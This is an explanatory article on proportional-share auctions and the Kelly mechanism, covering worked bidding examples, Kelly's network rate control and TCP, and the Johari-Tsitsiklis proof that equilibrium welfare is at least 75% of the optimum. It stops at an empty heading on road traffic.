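# Proportional-share allocation in auctions: the Kelly mechanism

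## What a proportional-share auction is

A proportional-share auction gives each bidder a share of the good equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. With n bidders, bidder i bids b_i and receives the fraction b_i / (b_1 + ... + b_n). When the good is divisible and every bidder pays its bid, the auction is called the Kelly mechanism, after the mathematician Frank Kelly, who proposed it in 1997 for allocating capacity on communication networks.

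The same rule is also used outside networks. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, note that economists who write about charity fundraising call it a raffle, while computer scientists have studied it as "proportional share", a way of dividing time on a shared machine. Bae and Kagel (2022), in *Selling shares to budget-constrained bidders*, list the privatisation of Russian assets and sales of cryptocurrency among its uses.

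Suppose three bidders offer 6, 3 and 1. The bids total 10, so the bidders get 60%, 30% and 10% of the good. All three pay the same price per unit, equivalent to 10 for the whole good, which is the sum of the bids. If the good were a network link carrying 100 megabits a second, they would get 60, 30 and 10 megabits a second at a price of 0.10 per megabit a second.

Nobody knows this price until all the bids are in. If the third bidder offers 2 instead of 1, the total rises to 11 and the first bidder's share falls to about 55%, although it still pays 6. Anyone who bids more than zero gets a share, which is unusual for an auction.

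### A share or a chance

If a good cannot be divided, the seller can hold a lottery in which each bidder's chance of winning the whole good equals the share they would otherwise have received. Contest theorists use both versions, and call the second a lottery contest or Tullock contest. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) uses the same formula for a contestant's share of the prize in one contest and the probability of winning it in the other.

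Whether the difference matters to a bidder depends on its valuation, meaning what each possible share is worth to it in money. Suppose the whole good is worth 25 to the bidder who offered 6. If its valuation is linear (value times share), a 60% share is worth 15, so the bidder gains 9 after paying 6. In the lottery it gains 19 with probability 0.6 and loses 6 with probability 0.4, which also averages 9. A risk-neutral bidder, one that cares only about the average, has no reason to bid differently in the two cases. *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that fractions and probabilities are interchangeable when utilities are linear.

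The two versions give the bidder different expected payoffs when the valuation is not linear. Suppose it is concave, so that each extra bit is worth no more than the last, and 60% of a network link covers nearly everything the bidder wants to do and is worth 20 out of the possible 25. Then the divided good leaves the bidder 14 better off, while the lottery still averages 9. Attitudes to risk matter too, and people in laboratories treat the versions differently even where theory predicts the same behaviour. Cason and colleagues found that participants put more effort into the lottery than into the shared-prize contest.

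The equivalence also depends on every bidder paying. *Quasi-Proportional Mechanisms* (2009), a study of single-item sales, distinguishes an all-pay lottery, where every bidder pays its bid, from a winner-pays lottery, where only the winner does. In a winner-pays lottery, the bidder above would pay 6 only 60% of the time, or 3.6 on average, and would want to bid more.

### Welfare, equilibrium and the price of anarchy

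Suppose the other two bidders also have linear valuations, and the whole good is worth about 14.3 to the second and 11.1 to the third. Social welfare is the sum of the bidders' valuations of what they receive. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 15 + 4.3 + 1.1, or about 20.4. Payments don't affect this total, because the 10 that the bidders pay goes to the seller. The maximum is 25, reached by giving the whole good to the first bidder, so the proportional split loses about 18% of the available value.

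The bids of 6, 3 and 1 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing its own bid alone. The first bidder, facing 4 in bids from the others, ends up 9 better off by bidding 6, but only about 8.9 better off by bidding 5 or 7. The same check works for the other two. The valuations were chosen to produce this equilibrium. An equilibrium does not always exist. Johari and Tsitsiklis observe that a lone bidder takes the whole good with any positive bid, so it can always do better by bidding a little less, and no bid is best.

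The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. The three-bidder game has only one equilibrium, so its ratio is 25 / 20.4, about 1.23. Theorists mostly want the largest value the ratio can reach over any number of bidders and any valuations of a given type. For the Kelly mechanism with concave valuations, Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that this maximum is 4/3, so equilibrium welfare is always at least 75% of the best possible. Karlin and Ré (2005), in their lecture notes *The Quality of Solutions*, find definitions of this kind "a little bit unsatisfying" because some simple and reasonable ways of learning to bid never settle at an equilibrium.

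The terminology in the original papers can be confusing because engineers often write "utility" for what economists call a valuation, and "payoff" for valuation minus payment, which economists call utility.

### How it differs from other auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction generalises the second-price idea to goods that several bidders can share.

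| Rule | What a bidder reports | Who receives something | What a recipient pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | One number | The highest bidder | Its own bid |
| Second-price | One number | The highest bidder | The second-highest bid |
| VCG | Its value for every possible share | Everyone included in the allocation with the highest total reported value | The loss it causes the other bidders |
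| Kelly mechanism | One number | Everyone who bids more than zero | Its own bid |

Bidders choose their bids to suit the auction format, so comparing formats at the same bids is misleading. With bids of 6, 3 and 1, a first-price seller collects 6, a second-price seller 3, and a seller using the Kelly mechanism 10. In a second-price auction, however, a bidder does best to bid its true value, because its own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding lower only risks missing a good price, and bidding higher only risks winning at a bad one. The three bidders would therefore bid their values of 25, 14.3 and 11.1, and the first would take the whole good for 14.3. The seller earns more than the 10 collected under the Kelly mechanism, and welfare is 25 instead of 20.4.

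With linear valuations and ample budgets, the proportional rule does worse on both revenue and efficiency. The case for it is stronger when bidders are short of money, or when the good should be split because bidders value the first part of it much more than the last. In laboratory experiments, Bae and Kagel found that the proportional rule beat the first-price auction on both measures when budgets were tight and lost to it when they were looser. When the good should be split, the natural alternative is VCG, but VCG requires each bidder to report a lot of information.

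### One number or a whole function

VCG is simple when each bidder wants just one unit. Each bidder then has one value, so it reports one number. Karlin and Ré work through a sale of several identical units in which the highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing value. With a single unit, this is the second-price auction.

A divisible good is harder. Suppose one bidder values a share x at 12x − 4x² and another values it at 8x − 4x². Both valuations are concave, so each extra sliver is worth less than the one before. To the first bidder, the first sliver is worth 12 per unit and the last only 4. Total value is highest when an extra sliver is worth the same to both, which happens when the first bidder has three quarters of the good and the second has one quarter. The VCG charges can then be calculated in two steps.

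- Without the first bidder, the second would have the whole good, worth 4 to it. It has a quarter, worth 1.75. The first bidder pays the difference, 2.25.
- Without the second bidder, the first would have the whole good, worth 8 to it. It has three quarters, worth 6.75. The second bidder pays 1.25.

The first bidder has paid 3 per unit and the second 5, so there is no common price. More importantly, the seller needed to know what each bidder would give for a little more of the good at any split that might have turned out best, and what the whole good was worth to each. The seller cannot tell beforehand which points on the curves will matter, so each bidder has to report the entire curve. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, call such a report "essentially an infinite-dimensional object". Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified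 Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, conclude that VCG is completely impractical here. That seems a little strong, since a bidder could approximate its curve with a few dozen points, but on a large network with many users even that is a lot of traffic. Karlin and Ré add that bidders may not want to reveal the whole function, and may not know it.

The Kelly mechanism needs only one number from each bidder because a bid is an amount to spend, not a description of the bidder's valuation. Johari and Tsitsiklis interpret a bid of w as a demand schedule: at a price of p per unit, the bidder takes w / p units. The seller only has to find the price at which these demands add up to the whole good, and that price is the sum of the bids. The bidder consults its valuation curve privately and needs only the price from the seller.

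In the two-bidder example, suppose both bidders expect a price of 6. At that price, the first wants three quarters of the good, so it bids 4.5, and the second wants a quarter, so it bids 1.5. The bids add up to 6, which matches the price they expected. The good is split exactly as under VCG, but each bidder submits one number instead of a function.

This only works if both bidders treat the price as fixed, but each bidder's own bid is part of the price. A bidder who accounts for that bids less. When both do, the equilibrium is a 60/40 split at a price of 2.88. Welfare falls from 8.5 to 8.32, a loss of about 2%, while the seller's income falls by more than half. Bidders also no longer have a bid that is best whatever the others do, as they would under VCG. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that no mechanism restricted to one-number bids can offer both such a bid and full efficiency.

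### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the rule using theory, simulations, experiments and data from real sales. A theorem covers every valuation that fits its assumptions, which no set of data can do, but it applies only to bidders who behave as it assumes. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) studies repeated play because the welfare guarantees for strategic bidders hold only at a Nash equilibrium. Simulations can test whether bidders who keep adjusting their bids reach that equilibrium. Bids did converge to it in simulations by Caragiannis and colleagues, though a simulation covers only the learning methods and valuations that its programmers chose.

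Laboratory experimenters can assign each participant a value for the good, so they can calculate exactly how much welfare the group lost. But participants usually play for small sums and have little practice. Real sales have higher stakes, and there are records of them to study. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) reports that several distributed computing systems have used the rule to allocate resources. Field records can show who took part, what they paid and how concentrated the shares were, but not what the good was worth to the buyers, so researchers have to infer efficiency.

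## Theory of price-taking bidders: Kelly's rate control

In the mid-1990s most Internet users paid a fixed fee for their connection, and the backbone operators charged nothing extra for volume. Users had no reason to send less when the network was full, and someone with an urgent transfer could not get more capacity than someone with a trivial one. Frank Kelly arrived at the proportional-share rule by treating the price and the sending rate as one problem. In *Tariffs and Traffic*, a June conference talk, Kelly (1997) predicted that software acting for users would blur the line between engineering questions, such as whether a network stays stable, and economic ones, such as how to charge for it.

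The theory covers elastic traffic, a term Kelly took from Scott Shenker. A user with elastic traffic has a valuation that is increasing and concave in its rate. File transfers and web pages fit this well. A telephone call does not, because it is useless below some minimum rate and gains little from a rate above it. Suppose a link has room for nine calls and ten people each value a call at 1. At any price below 1 all ten want to call, and at any price above 1 nobody does, so a price alone cannot limit the calls to nine.

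### Splitting the problem in two

The model is a network of links, each with a fixed capacity. User r sends data along a fixed route at rate x_r and gets utility U_r(x_r). The system problem is to choose the rates that maximise the sum of the users' utilities without exceeding any link's capacity.

An operator who knew every utility function could solve this on a computer. But the operator does not know them, and the users know nothing about the capacities or about each other. Kelly's 1997 paper *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic* split the system problem into two smaller ones:

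- The user problem. User r sees a charge of λ_r per unit of rate and picks the payment w_r that maximises U_r(w_r / λ_r) − w_r.
- The network problem. The operator takes the payments as given and picks the rates that maximise the sum of w_r log x_r, within the link capacities.

Users can solve their problem without knowing anything about the network, and the operator can solve its own without knowing any utility function. Kelly proved that there are always charges at which the two solutions agree, meaning that each user's payment equals the charge times the rate the operator allots, and that these rates also solve the system problem. Total utility is highest when the network shares its resources in proportion to what users choose to pay, as Sally Floyd and Jeonghoon Mo summarise the result in *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion Control*, a reading guide from the networking research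 centre ICIR.

The operator uses w log x for its slope, not as a guess about what users want. That slope is w/x, the price the user pays per unit of rate. A user who has chosen w well has made U'(x), the value of a little more rate, equal to this price. At the solution, w log x therefore has the same slope as the user's real utility function, so the rates that maximise the sum of w log x across users also maximise their total real utility.

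### One link

On a single link of capacity C, let p be the price per unit of rate. A price-taking user treats p as fixed, gets rate x = w/p for a payment of w, and so chooses w to maximise U(w/p) − w. One more unit of money buys 1/p of rate, which is worth U'(x)/p, so the user keeps adding money until U'(x) = p. If U'(0) < p, the user pays nothing.

Every user who receives capacity therefore has the same marginal utility p, so moving a small amount of capacity from one user to another gains nothing. Larger shifts do not help either. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so any other set of rates y that fits on the link satisfies U_i(y_i) ≤ U_i(x_i) + p(y_i − x_i) for each user i. Summing over all users gives ΣU_i(y_i) ≤ ΣU_i(x_i) + p(Σy_i − Σx_i). The rates x already fill the link, so Σy_i is at most Σx_i, and x maximizes total utility.

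Now the operator's side. To maximise the sum of w_i log x_i, the operator must reach a point where a little more capacity would add the same amount to the sum whoever got it. For user i that amount is w_i/x_i. Call it p. Then x_i = w_i/p, the rates add up to C only if p is the sum of the payments divided by C, and so

x_i = C × w_i / (w_1 + ... + w_n)

This is the proportional-share rule.

The users don't need to know p in advance, but they need some way to find it. Consider again the two bidders who value a share x of the good at 12x − 4x² and 8x − 4x². If both expect a price of 5, the first wants seven eighths of the good and bids 4.375, while the second wants three eighths and bids 1.875. The price is the sum of the bids, 6.25. If they bid again expecting 6.25, the price becomes 5.86, and further rounds give 6.07 and 5.97. Each round roughly halves the distance to 6, the price at which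 the good is split efficiently.

This naive procedure doesn't always work. Near the right price, a 1% rise cuts these bidders' combined demand by 1.5%. If it cut demand by more than 2%, the price would overshoot by more each round. Any practical version has to control how fast bidders react.

### Proportional fairness

With several links there is usually no simple formula for the rates, but Kelly described the solution to the network problem as weighted proportionally fair. Rates x are proportionally fair if, for any other feasible rates y, the proportional changes (y_r − x_r)/x_r add up to zero or less. In the weighted version, each user's change is multiplied by w_r. This definition is equivalent to the network problem because a small step from x towards y changes the sum of w_r log x_r in proportion to the weighted sum of the proportional changes. If no y makes that weighted sum positive,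 x maximizes the sum of w_r log x_r. Crowcroft and Oechslin (1998), in *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP*, express the weights in terms of money, so one connection with a price of two gets as much as two connections with a price of one.

A small network shows how proportional fairness differs from other ideas of fairness. Two links in a row each have capacity 1. One flow crosses both links, and each link also carries a flow of its own. If the long flow has rate x, the two short flows can each have rate 1 − x. With equal weights, the proportionally fair allocation maximises log x + 2 log(1 − x). The slope, 1/x − 2/(1 − x), is zero at x = 1/3.

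Max-min fairness gives priority to the smallest flow, so no gain to a larger flow, however big, can justify a loss to a smaller one. Here it gives all three flows 1/2. Maximizing total throughput would instead shut out the long flow, which uses two units of capacity for each unit it delivers. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, puts all of these allocations on one scale devised by Mo and Walrand. Each user has the utility w x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or w log x when α = 1, and a larger α gives more protection to small flows.

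| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput (α near 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| α = 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness (α very large) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

In the table, moving from the proportionally fair rates to the max-min rates raises the long flow's rate by 50% and cuts each short flow's rate by 25%. These proportional changes sum to zero, which the definition allows. Moving the other way cuts the long flow's rate by a third and raises each short flow's rate by a third. The changes then sum to a gain of one third, so the max-min rates are not proportionally fair.

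Prices also explain why the long flow gets less. If each user pays 1, a short flow gets 2/3, so capacity on either link costs 1.5 per unit. The long flow has to buy capacity on both links, which costs 3 per unit, so its payment of 1 buys 1/3.

The right share for the long flow depends on the users, so it isn't always 1/3. If the long flow's user cared enough to pay 2, all three flows would get 1/2. With a payment of w, the long flow gets w/(w + 2), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Kelly proves in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* that in a network with fixed routes, any given set of rates can be produced by some choice of weights. Proportional fairness with fixed weights is therefore only a convention for sharing capacity. It becomes efficient when users choose and pay for their own weights.

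On a single link, a user's share is proportional to its weight only when α = 1. When α = 2, the share is proportional to the square root of the weight, so doubling the weight increases the share by at most 41%.

### The rate-control algorithm

Solving the network problem centrally would mean collecting every payment and every route in one place, over and over, as transfers start and stop. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that the computers at the edge of the network can reach the same answer by adjusting their own sending rates:

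dx_r/dt = κ_r × (w_r − x_r × M_r)

The left side is how fast user r's sending rate is changing. M_r is a congestion signal. Each link marks a fraction of the packets passing through it that grows with the link's load. M_r is the sum of these fractions along the user's route, so x_r × M_r is the rate at which the user receives marks. The user's computer raises the sending rate steadily, by an amount that depends on the weight w_r, and lowers it a little for every mark it receives. The constant κ_r sets how fast the rate adjusts but doesn't affect the value it settles at.

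The rate settles where the two terms balance, at x_r = w_r / M_r. This is the one-link formula with the marking fraction in place of the price.

Suppose two users with weights 2 and 1 share a link of 100 megabits a second that marks 3% of packets when it is full, and both start at 50. Each receives marks on 1.5 megabits a second. The bracket is 2 − 1.5 for the first user, so its rate rises, and 1 − 1.5 for the second, so its rate falls. The rates settle at 66.7 and 33.3, where the marked traffic equals each user's weight. Each computer adjusts its rate without any information about the other user's weight or existence.

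Kelly's proof that this always works treats the algorithm as climbing a hill. Give each link a congestion cost equal to the area under its marking curve, from zero load up to the current one, and consider the height

(sum of w_r log x_r) − (sum of the links' congestion costs)

The slope of this height in the direction of x_r is w_r/x_r − M_r, which is the bracket in the algorithm divided by x_r. Each rate therefore moves in the direction that raises the height, and stops only when the slope is zero. The height is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, and the rates converge to it from any starting point. Mathematicians call a quantity that moves in only one direction along every path a Lyapunov function.

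The weights have been fixed so far. If each user instead acts as a price-taker, it keeps adjusting w_r so that its current charge per unit of rate, w_r/x_r, equals its marginal utility. Kelly reports that the rates then converge to the maximum of total utility minus total congestion cost. This is the system problem with the fixed capacity replaced by a cost that rises as a link fills up.

In a second version of the algorithm, each link raises its price when it carries more traffic than that price corresponds to and lowers it when it carries less. Each user r sends at a rate of w_r divided by the total price along its route. The process resembles the economic model of an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply meets demand. Both versions settle at the same rates.

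Feedback reaches users after a delay, which can keep their rates from settling. For one link whose users all have the same feedback delay T, Kelly finds that the total rate settles without overshooting if κT(m + ym') is less than about 0.37. Here y is the total rate at equilibrium, m is the marking fraction there, and m' is how steeply that fraction rises with load. If the value is between 0.37 and about 1.57, the rate still settles but may overshoot first. Long delays, users who adjust quickly and links that react sharply to load all increase the value and make instability more likely, as over-sensitive bidders do in the simple bidding rounds above.

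### TCP as an accidental market

TCP, the protocol behind most Internet transfers, was already doing something similar. Van Jacobson developed its congestion control in 1988, about ten years before Kelly's theory. A TCP sender adds roughly one packet per round trip to the amount it has in flight and halves that amount when it loses a packet, so a lost packet serves the same purpose as a mark.

TCP does not follow Kelly's algorithm exactly. A faster flow loses more packets and also cuts its rate by more at each loss, so the downward pressure on its rate grows with the square of that rate. For a small loss fraction q and round-trip time T, the rate settles near √2 / (T√q) packets a second. This corresponds to α = 2 with a weight of 2/T² in Mo and Walrand's family. On the two-link network, the long flow would get about 0.41 if all round-trip times were equal, a little more than under proportional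 fairness.

Round trips are rarely equal, and TCP favours short ones. With the same packet loss, a flow with a round trip of 20 milliseconds gets ten times the rate of one with 200. Kelly gives an example of how this can distort the network itself. A company is choosing between two sites for a cache, a server that keeps copies of popular pages. One site is behind two short, congested links, and the other is behind one short, congested link and a long, empty one. Once the long link's round trip is about two and a half times a short link's, users get faster transfers from the nearer site, behind the two congested links, even though it uses twice as much scarce capacity.

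*Stochastic Network Utility Maximization* (Yi and Chiang, 2008), a review of the decade after Kelly's paper, calls this kind of analysis reverse engineering, in which theorists work out which optimisation problem is solved by a protocol that engineers designed by intuition. Princeton University's *Lecture 15* matches one variant, TCP Vegas, to logarithmic utilities, which makes it proportionally fair. The analysis explains where TCP settles but does not show that the outcome is efficient, because nobody chose the implied utilities to match what users care about.

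### Selling a heavier connection

Crowcroft and Oechslin, then at University College London, tried to turn the theory into a service. Their test case was the UK's system of web caches, which fetched American pages over a congested transatlantic link. A receiving computer can cap a connection's speed by limiting its receive buffer, the memory set aside for incoming data. They proposed applying the proportional-share rule to this memory, giving connection i a buffer of B × k_i / (k_1 + ... + k_n), where k_i is what its user pays and B is the amount of data that can be in transit at once.

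In the prototype, speed rose in line with buffer size up to 6 kilobytes, beyond which packet loss limited it. The server must resize every buffer whenever a connection starts or stops, and the method works only if all the connections share one bottleneck and end at the same machine.

Their more general proposal, MulTCP, is a TCP connection that behaves like N ordinary ones. Each round trip, it adds N packets to its window (the data it has in flight) instead of one, and after a loss it cuts the window by a fraction 1/(2N) instead of half. On a single bottleneck where all flows have the same round-trip time and loss rate, rates are proportional to N, so users who pay in proportion to N get proportional shares. Over several links, the rates still follow the α = 2 pattern, not Kelly's.

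Crowcroft and Oechslin simulated one MulTCP connection against an ordinary one, with 20 other flows on the same link. For N between 1 and 2, the MulTCP connection got about N times the ordinary rate. For larger N, it never got more than 2.5 times the ordinary rate with three of the four TCP variants, because several losses in quick succession can stall a connection completely, while N separate connections rarely all stall together. With the fourth variant, which tells the sender exactly which packets arrived, the rate stayed proportional to N up to an N of about 10. When all 22 connections used the same N, their speeds, adjusted for round-trip time, varied by 5 to 10% around the average for small N, and by more as N grew.

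Charging users turned out to be harder than dividing the bandwidth, because the operator has to know each connection's N. Measuring a connection's speed at one link does not reveal N, since a bottleneck elsewhere may be slowing an aggressive flow. Crowcroft and Oechslin suggested that senders declare their N and that providers bill for N multiplied by time, inspecting random connections to catch anyone who under-declares. They also worried that if a share cost too little, everyone would buy more, packet losses would climb and the network could collapse, so they proposed setting the price high enough to prevent this.

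Gibbens and Kelly (1999), in *Resource pricing and the evolution of congestion control*, proposed a simpler scheme that charges a small fixed amount for each mark. In Kelly's algorithm, a user whose rate has settled receives marks at a rate of exactly w_r, and so pays w_r without having to declare it. A user whose software sends more aggressively receives more marks and pays more. I think this is a much better design because nobody has to police the weights.

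The marks must measure the harm an extra packet does to everyone else. In Kelly's analysis of a queue with limited space, an extra packet causes one more loss if it arrives during a busy period in which a packet is later lost, and otherwise it causes none. A router cannot determine which case applies while the packet is passing through, so it has to approximate. Marking packets according to how often the queue is long can understate the harm many times over. In Kelly's example, traffic chooses its own route based on such marks, and adding a link to the network slows every connection.

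### What became of the charges

By 2003 the Internet Engineering Task Force had made one part of the machinery for Kelly's rate control, explicit congestion notification, a proposed standard. It lets routers mark packets instead of dropping them. But ordinary users do not pay for marks, and MulTCP remained a research protocol. Many mobile base stations apply the same fairness criterion without payments, using a proportional-fair scheduler to decide which phone to serve next.

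Briscoe (2007) revived the argument a decade later in *Flow Rate Fairness*, attacking the idea, which underlies TCP and several other protocols, that controlling the relative speeds of flows is enough to make a network fair. Users can get around equal speeds by opening more connections or keeping them running longer, and a charge for congestion closes both loopholes. A memo in the IETF's document series replied that rough equality between flows was still a suitable goal for simple best-effort traffic, though not the only possible one.

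The IETF then asked a working group to design a way for senders to tell the network how much congestion they met, and Mathis and Briscoe (2015) described the general mechanism in *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts, Abstract Mechanism, and Requirements*. With that information, a provider could hold customers responsible for the congestion they cause, whether or not it billed them. The IETF's *Concluded WG Congestion Exposure (conex)* lists five documents, three informational and two experimental, none of them a standard. When the IETF closed the group, it still hoped for experimental results from operational networks (*WG Action*, 2016).

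This history is weak evidence about the theory, because operators never ran the market that Kelly described and nobody has seen whether it would have shared capacity well. The history does suggest that the cost of metering and policing, which the equations leave out, matters a great deal.

### The assumption that nobody moves the price

All the efficiency results above assume that users take the price as given. In a footnote, Kelly calls this assumption reasonable when there are many users and adds that interesting game-theoretic questions arise without it. The number of users matters because, on one link, a user who pays 1% more raises the price by 1% times its share of the capacity. With a thousand equal users, that increase is 0.001%, which each user can ignore. A bidder with 60% of the capacity raises the price by 0.6%, and gains by bidding less than a price-taker would.

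Observing the algorithm converge would not settle the matter either, because the proof assumes that each user follows the price-taking formula for w_r. Price-anticipating bidders, who allow for their own effect on the price, would use a different formula, and Kelly's model does not cover how much welfare or income is lost as a result.

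## Theory of price-anticipating bidders: the 75% guarantee

A bidder that wants most of the good should account for its own effect on the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis derived their 75% guarantee by analyzing the case where every bidder does so.

### The equilibrium condition

Take a good of size 1, so that the price p per unit equals the sum of the bids, and write U_i(x_i) for bidder i's valuation of a share x_i. A price-taker expects one more unit of money to buy 1/p of the good. It buys less than that, because the extra money raises the price and so shrinks what the bidder's earlier money was buying. Differentiating the share b_i / (b_1 + ... + b_n) with respect to b_i gives (1 − x_i)/p. Bidder i keeps adding money until the last unit of money buys exactly one unit of value, which happens when

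U_i'(x_i) × (1 − x_i) = p

A bidder stays out if even its first sliver is worth no more than the price, that is, if U_i'(0) ≤ p.

A price-taker stops at U_i'(x_i) = p, whereas a price-anticipating bidder stops at U_i'(x_i)(1 − x_i) = p. The price-anticipating bidder therefore acts as though a little more of the good cost p/(1 − x_i) per unit. That is about 1% above the going price for a bidder with 1% of the good, double the going price for a bidder with half, and ten times the going price for a bidder with 90%. Large bidders therefore stop buying while a little more of the good is still worth much more to them than to their smaller rivals, who get it instead. All the lost welfare comes from this difference in marginal value. An employer that dominates a local labour market hires fewer people than it would at a fixed wage for the same reason, since hiring one more person raises the wage of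 everyone already on the payroll.

### Two bidders worth 10 and 5

Suppose two bidders have linear valuations, and the whole good is worth 10 to the first and 5 to the second. The slopes are constant, so the condition becomes 10(1 − x) = 5x, where x is the first bidder's share. This gives x = 2/3 and a price of 3.33, with the first bidder bidding 2.22 and the second 1.11.

If the rival bids 1.11, the first bidder gains a net 4.44 by bidding 2.22. Raising the bid to 3.33 would get it three quarters of the good but reduce its net gain to 4.17. If it bid 10, as a price-taker would, it would get 90% of the good, worth 9, and lose 1.

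Welfare is 6.67 + 1.67 = 8.33, compared with 10 if the first bidder had everything. The loss of 1.67 arises because a third of the good went to the second bidder, who values it at 5 less per unit. If the bidders were price-takers, the price would be 10, and the first bidder would get the whole good and pay the seller its full value. Price-anticipating bidders pay the seller 3.33 in total.

The seller can earn little even when welfare is high. If the second bidder's value were 0.1 instead of 5, the first would get 99% of the good and welfare would be 9.90, but the bids would total only about 0.10.

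### One equilibrium, and a quick bound of one half

The theorem in the 2004 paper applies to two or more bidders whose valuations are nonnegative, concave, strictly increasing and smooth. Their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and welfare at that equilibrium is at least 75% of the maximum. Johari and Tsitsiklis credit the existence and uniqueness of this equilibrium to Bruce Hajek and G. Gopalakrishnan, who showed in 2002 that strategic bidders reach the same allocation as price-takers with different valuations would.

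To get those different valuations, replace each U_i by a modified version whose slope is U_i'(x)(1 − x):

Û_i(x) = (1 − x) U_i(x) + (the area under U_i between 0 and x)

At an equilibrium, every bidder with a positive share has the same modified slope, p. The same condition holds for a split that maximises the sum of the modified valuations, and any split that meets it is a maximum. Each modified slope falls strictly as the share grows, so only one split maximises the sum and the game has only one equilibrium.

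The modified valuations also give an easy first bound on the welfare loss. Û_i(x) is a weighted average of U_i(x) and the average height of the valuation curve between 0 and x. That average height is at most U_i(x), and it is at least half of U_i(x) because the curve is concave and starts at zero or above. Û_i(x) therefore lies between half of U_i(x) and U_i(x), so welfare at the equilibrium is at least the sum of the modified valuations there. The equilibrium maximises this sum, so the sum is at least as large there as at the efficient split, where it is at least half the best possible welfare. So the equilibrium loses at most half of the best possible welfare.

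### From one half to three quarters

The sharper bound comes from finding the worst game directly, in three steps.

We can replace each concave valuation with a straight line through zero that has the same slope at the bidder's equilibrium share. The equilibrium condition depends on each valuation only through this slope, so the same bids are still an equilibrium.

The swap can only lower the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare. The first step replaces each curve with its tangent at the equilibrium share. Equilibrium welfare stays the same, and the best possible welfare can only rise, because a concave curve never goes above its tangent. The second step slides each tangent down until it passes through the origin. This subtracts the same amount from both totals, which lowers the ratio of the smaller to the larger.

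The two bidders with valuations 12x − 4x² and 8x − 4x² split the resource 60/40 at equilibrium and achieve 98% of the maximum welfare. At that split, their valuations have slopes of 7.2 and 4.8. If the valuations were instead straight lines through the origin with those slopes, equilibrium welfare would be 6.24 out of a possible 7.2, or 87%.

With linear valuations, welfare is highest when the bidder with the steepest slope gets the whole good. If we measure money so that this slope is 1, the maximum welfare is also 1. Let x be this bidder's equilibrium share. The equilibrium condition then sets the price at 1 − x. A rival with share y must have slope (1 − x)/(1 − y), which is above 1 − x but approaches it as y shrinks to zero. The rivals together hold 1 − x of the good, so they add at least (1 − x)² to welfare. Their contribution is close to this minimum when there are many of them with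 equally small shares.

Welfare is now at least x + (1 − x)², which equals 3/4 + (x − 1/2)². This bound is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4.

### Building the worst case

Keep the bidder worth 10 and add more rivals worth 5 each.

| Rivals worth 5 | Top bidder's share | Price | Welfare (best is 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 4.76 | 7.62 |
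| 100 | 50.2% | 4.98 | 7.51 |
| Limit | 50.0% | 5.00 | 7.50 |

A single rival also has market power, so it holds back too. With a hundred rivals, each has almost none, so they bid the price up to nearly 5, which is what the good is worth to each of them. At that price the top bidder stops at half the good, although any additional share is worth twice the price to it.

Suppose the top bidder values the good at 10 and faces countless small rivals. Welfare is lowest, at 7.5, when the rivals value the good at 5 each. If they valued it at 8, they would take 80% of it, but welfare would be 8.4 because they value it nearly as much as the top bidder does. Welfare would also be 8.4 if they valued it at 2, since each unit they got would lose more welfare but they would get only 20% of the good.

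No actual auction reaches exactly 75%, since that would take infinitely many bidders. With two bidders and linear valuations, the lowest possible efficiency is 82.8%, when the second bidder values the good at about 41% of the first bidder's value. The example of 10 and 5 is therefore close to the worst case for two such bidders. But Johari and Tsitsiklis show that efficiency can come arbitrarily close to 75%, so no proof could establish a higher guarantee for the Kelly mechanism. That would require a different rule, and Caragiannis and colleagues describe a family of rules in which the Kelly mechanism has the weakest guarantee.

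### Small bidders, not many bidders

The expression in the last step of the proof also bounds the loss in a particular auction. The loss is at most 1 − x − (1 − x)² = x(1 − x), where x is the largest equilibrium share. If nobody gets more than 10% of the good, the loss is at most 9%, and if nobody gets more than 1%, it is below 1%. When all shares are small, the factors (1 − x_i) in the equilibrium condition are all close to 1, so a little more of the good is worth nearly the same to every bidder, and moving small amounts between bidders would gain little.

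This qualifies Kelly's remark that price-taking is a reasonable assumption when there are many users. In the table, adding bidders made the outcome worse because one of them stayed large. Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015) note in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* that adding dummy players to a game doesn't change its equilibria, so having many players is not enough to make it efficient. They study large games in general, not the proportional-share rule.

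A seller can get a tighter figure from the shares alone. At an equilibrium, each active bidder's slope is proportional to 1/(1 − x_i), so the shares reveal the slopes up to a common scale, and the first step of the proof turns the slopes into a bound. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, equilibrium welfare is at least

0.6 + 0.3 × (0.4/0.7) + 0.1 × (0.4/0.9) = 0.816

of the best possible. The seller does not need to know any valuation to work this out, but does have to believe that the bidders have concave valuations and have reached equilibrium.

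### The same number in road traffic

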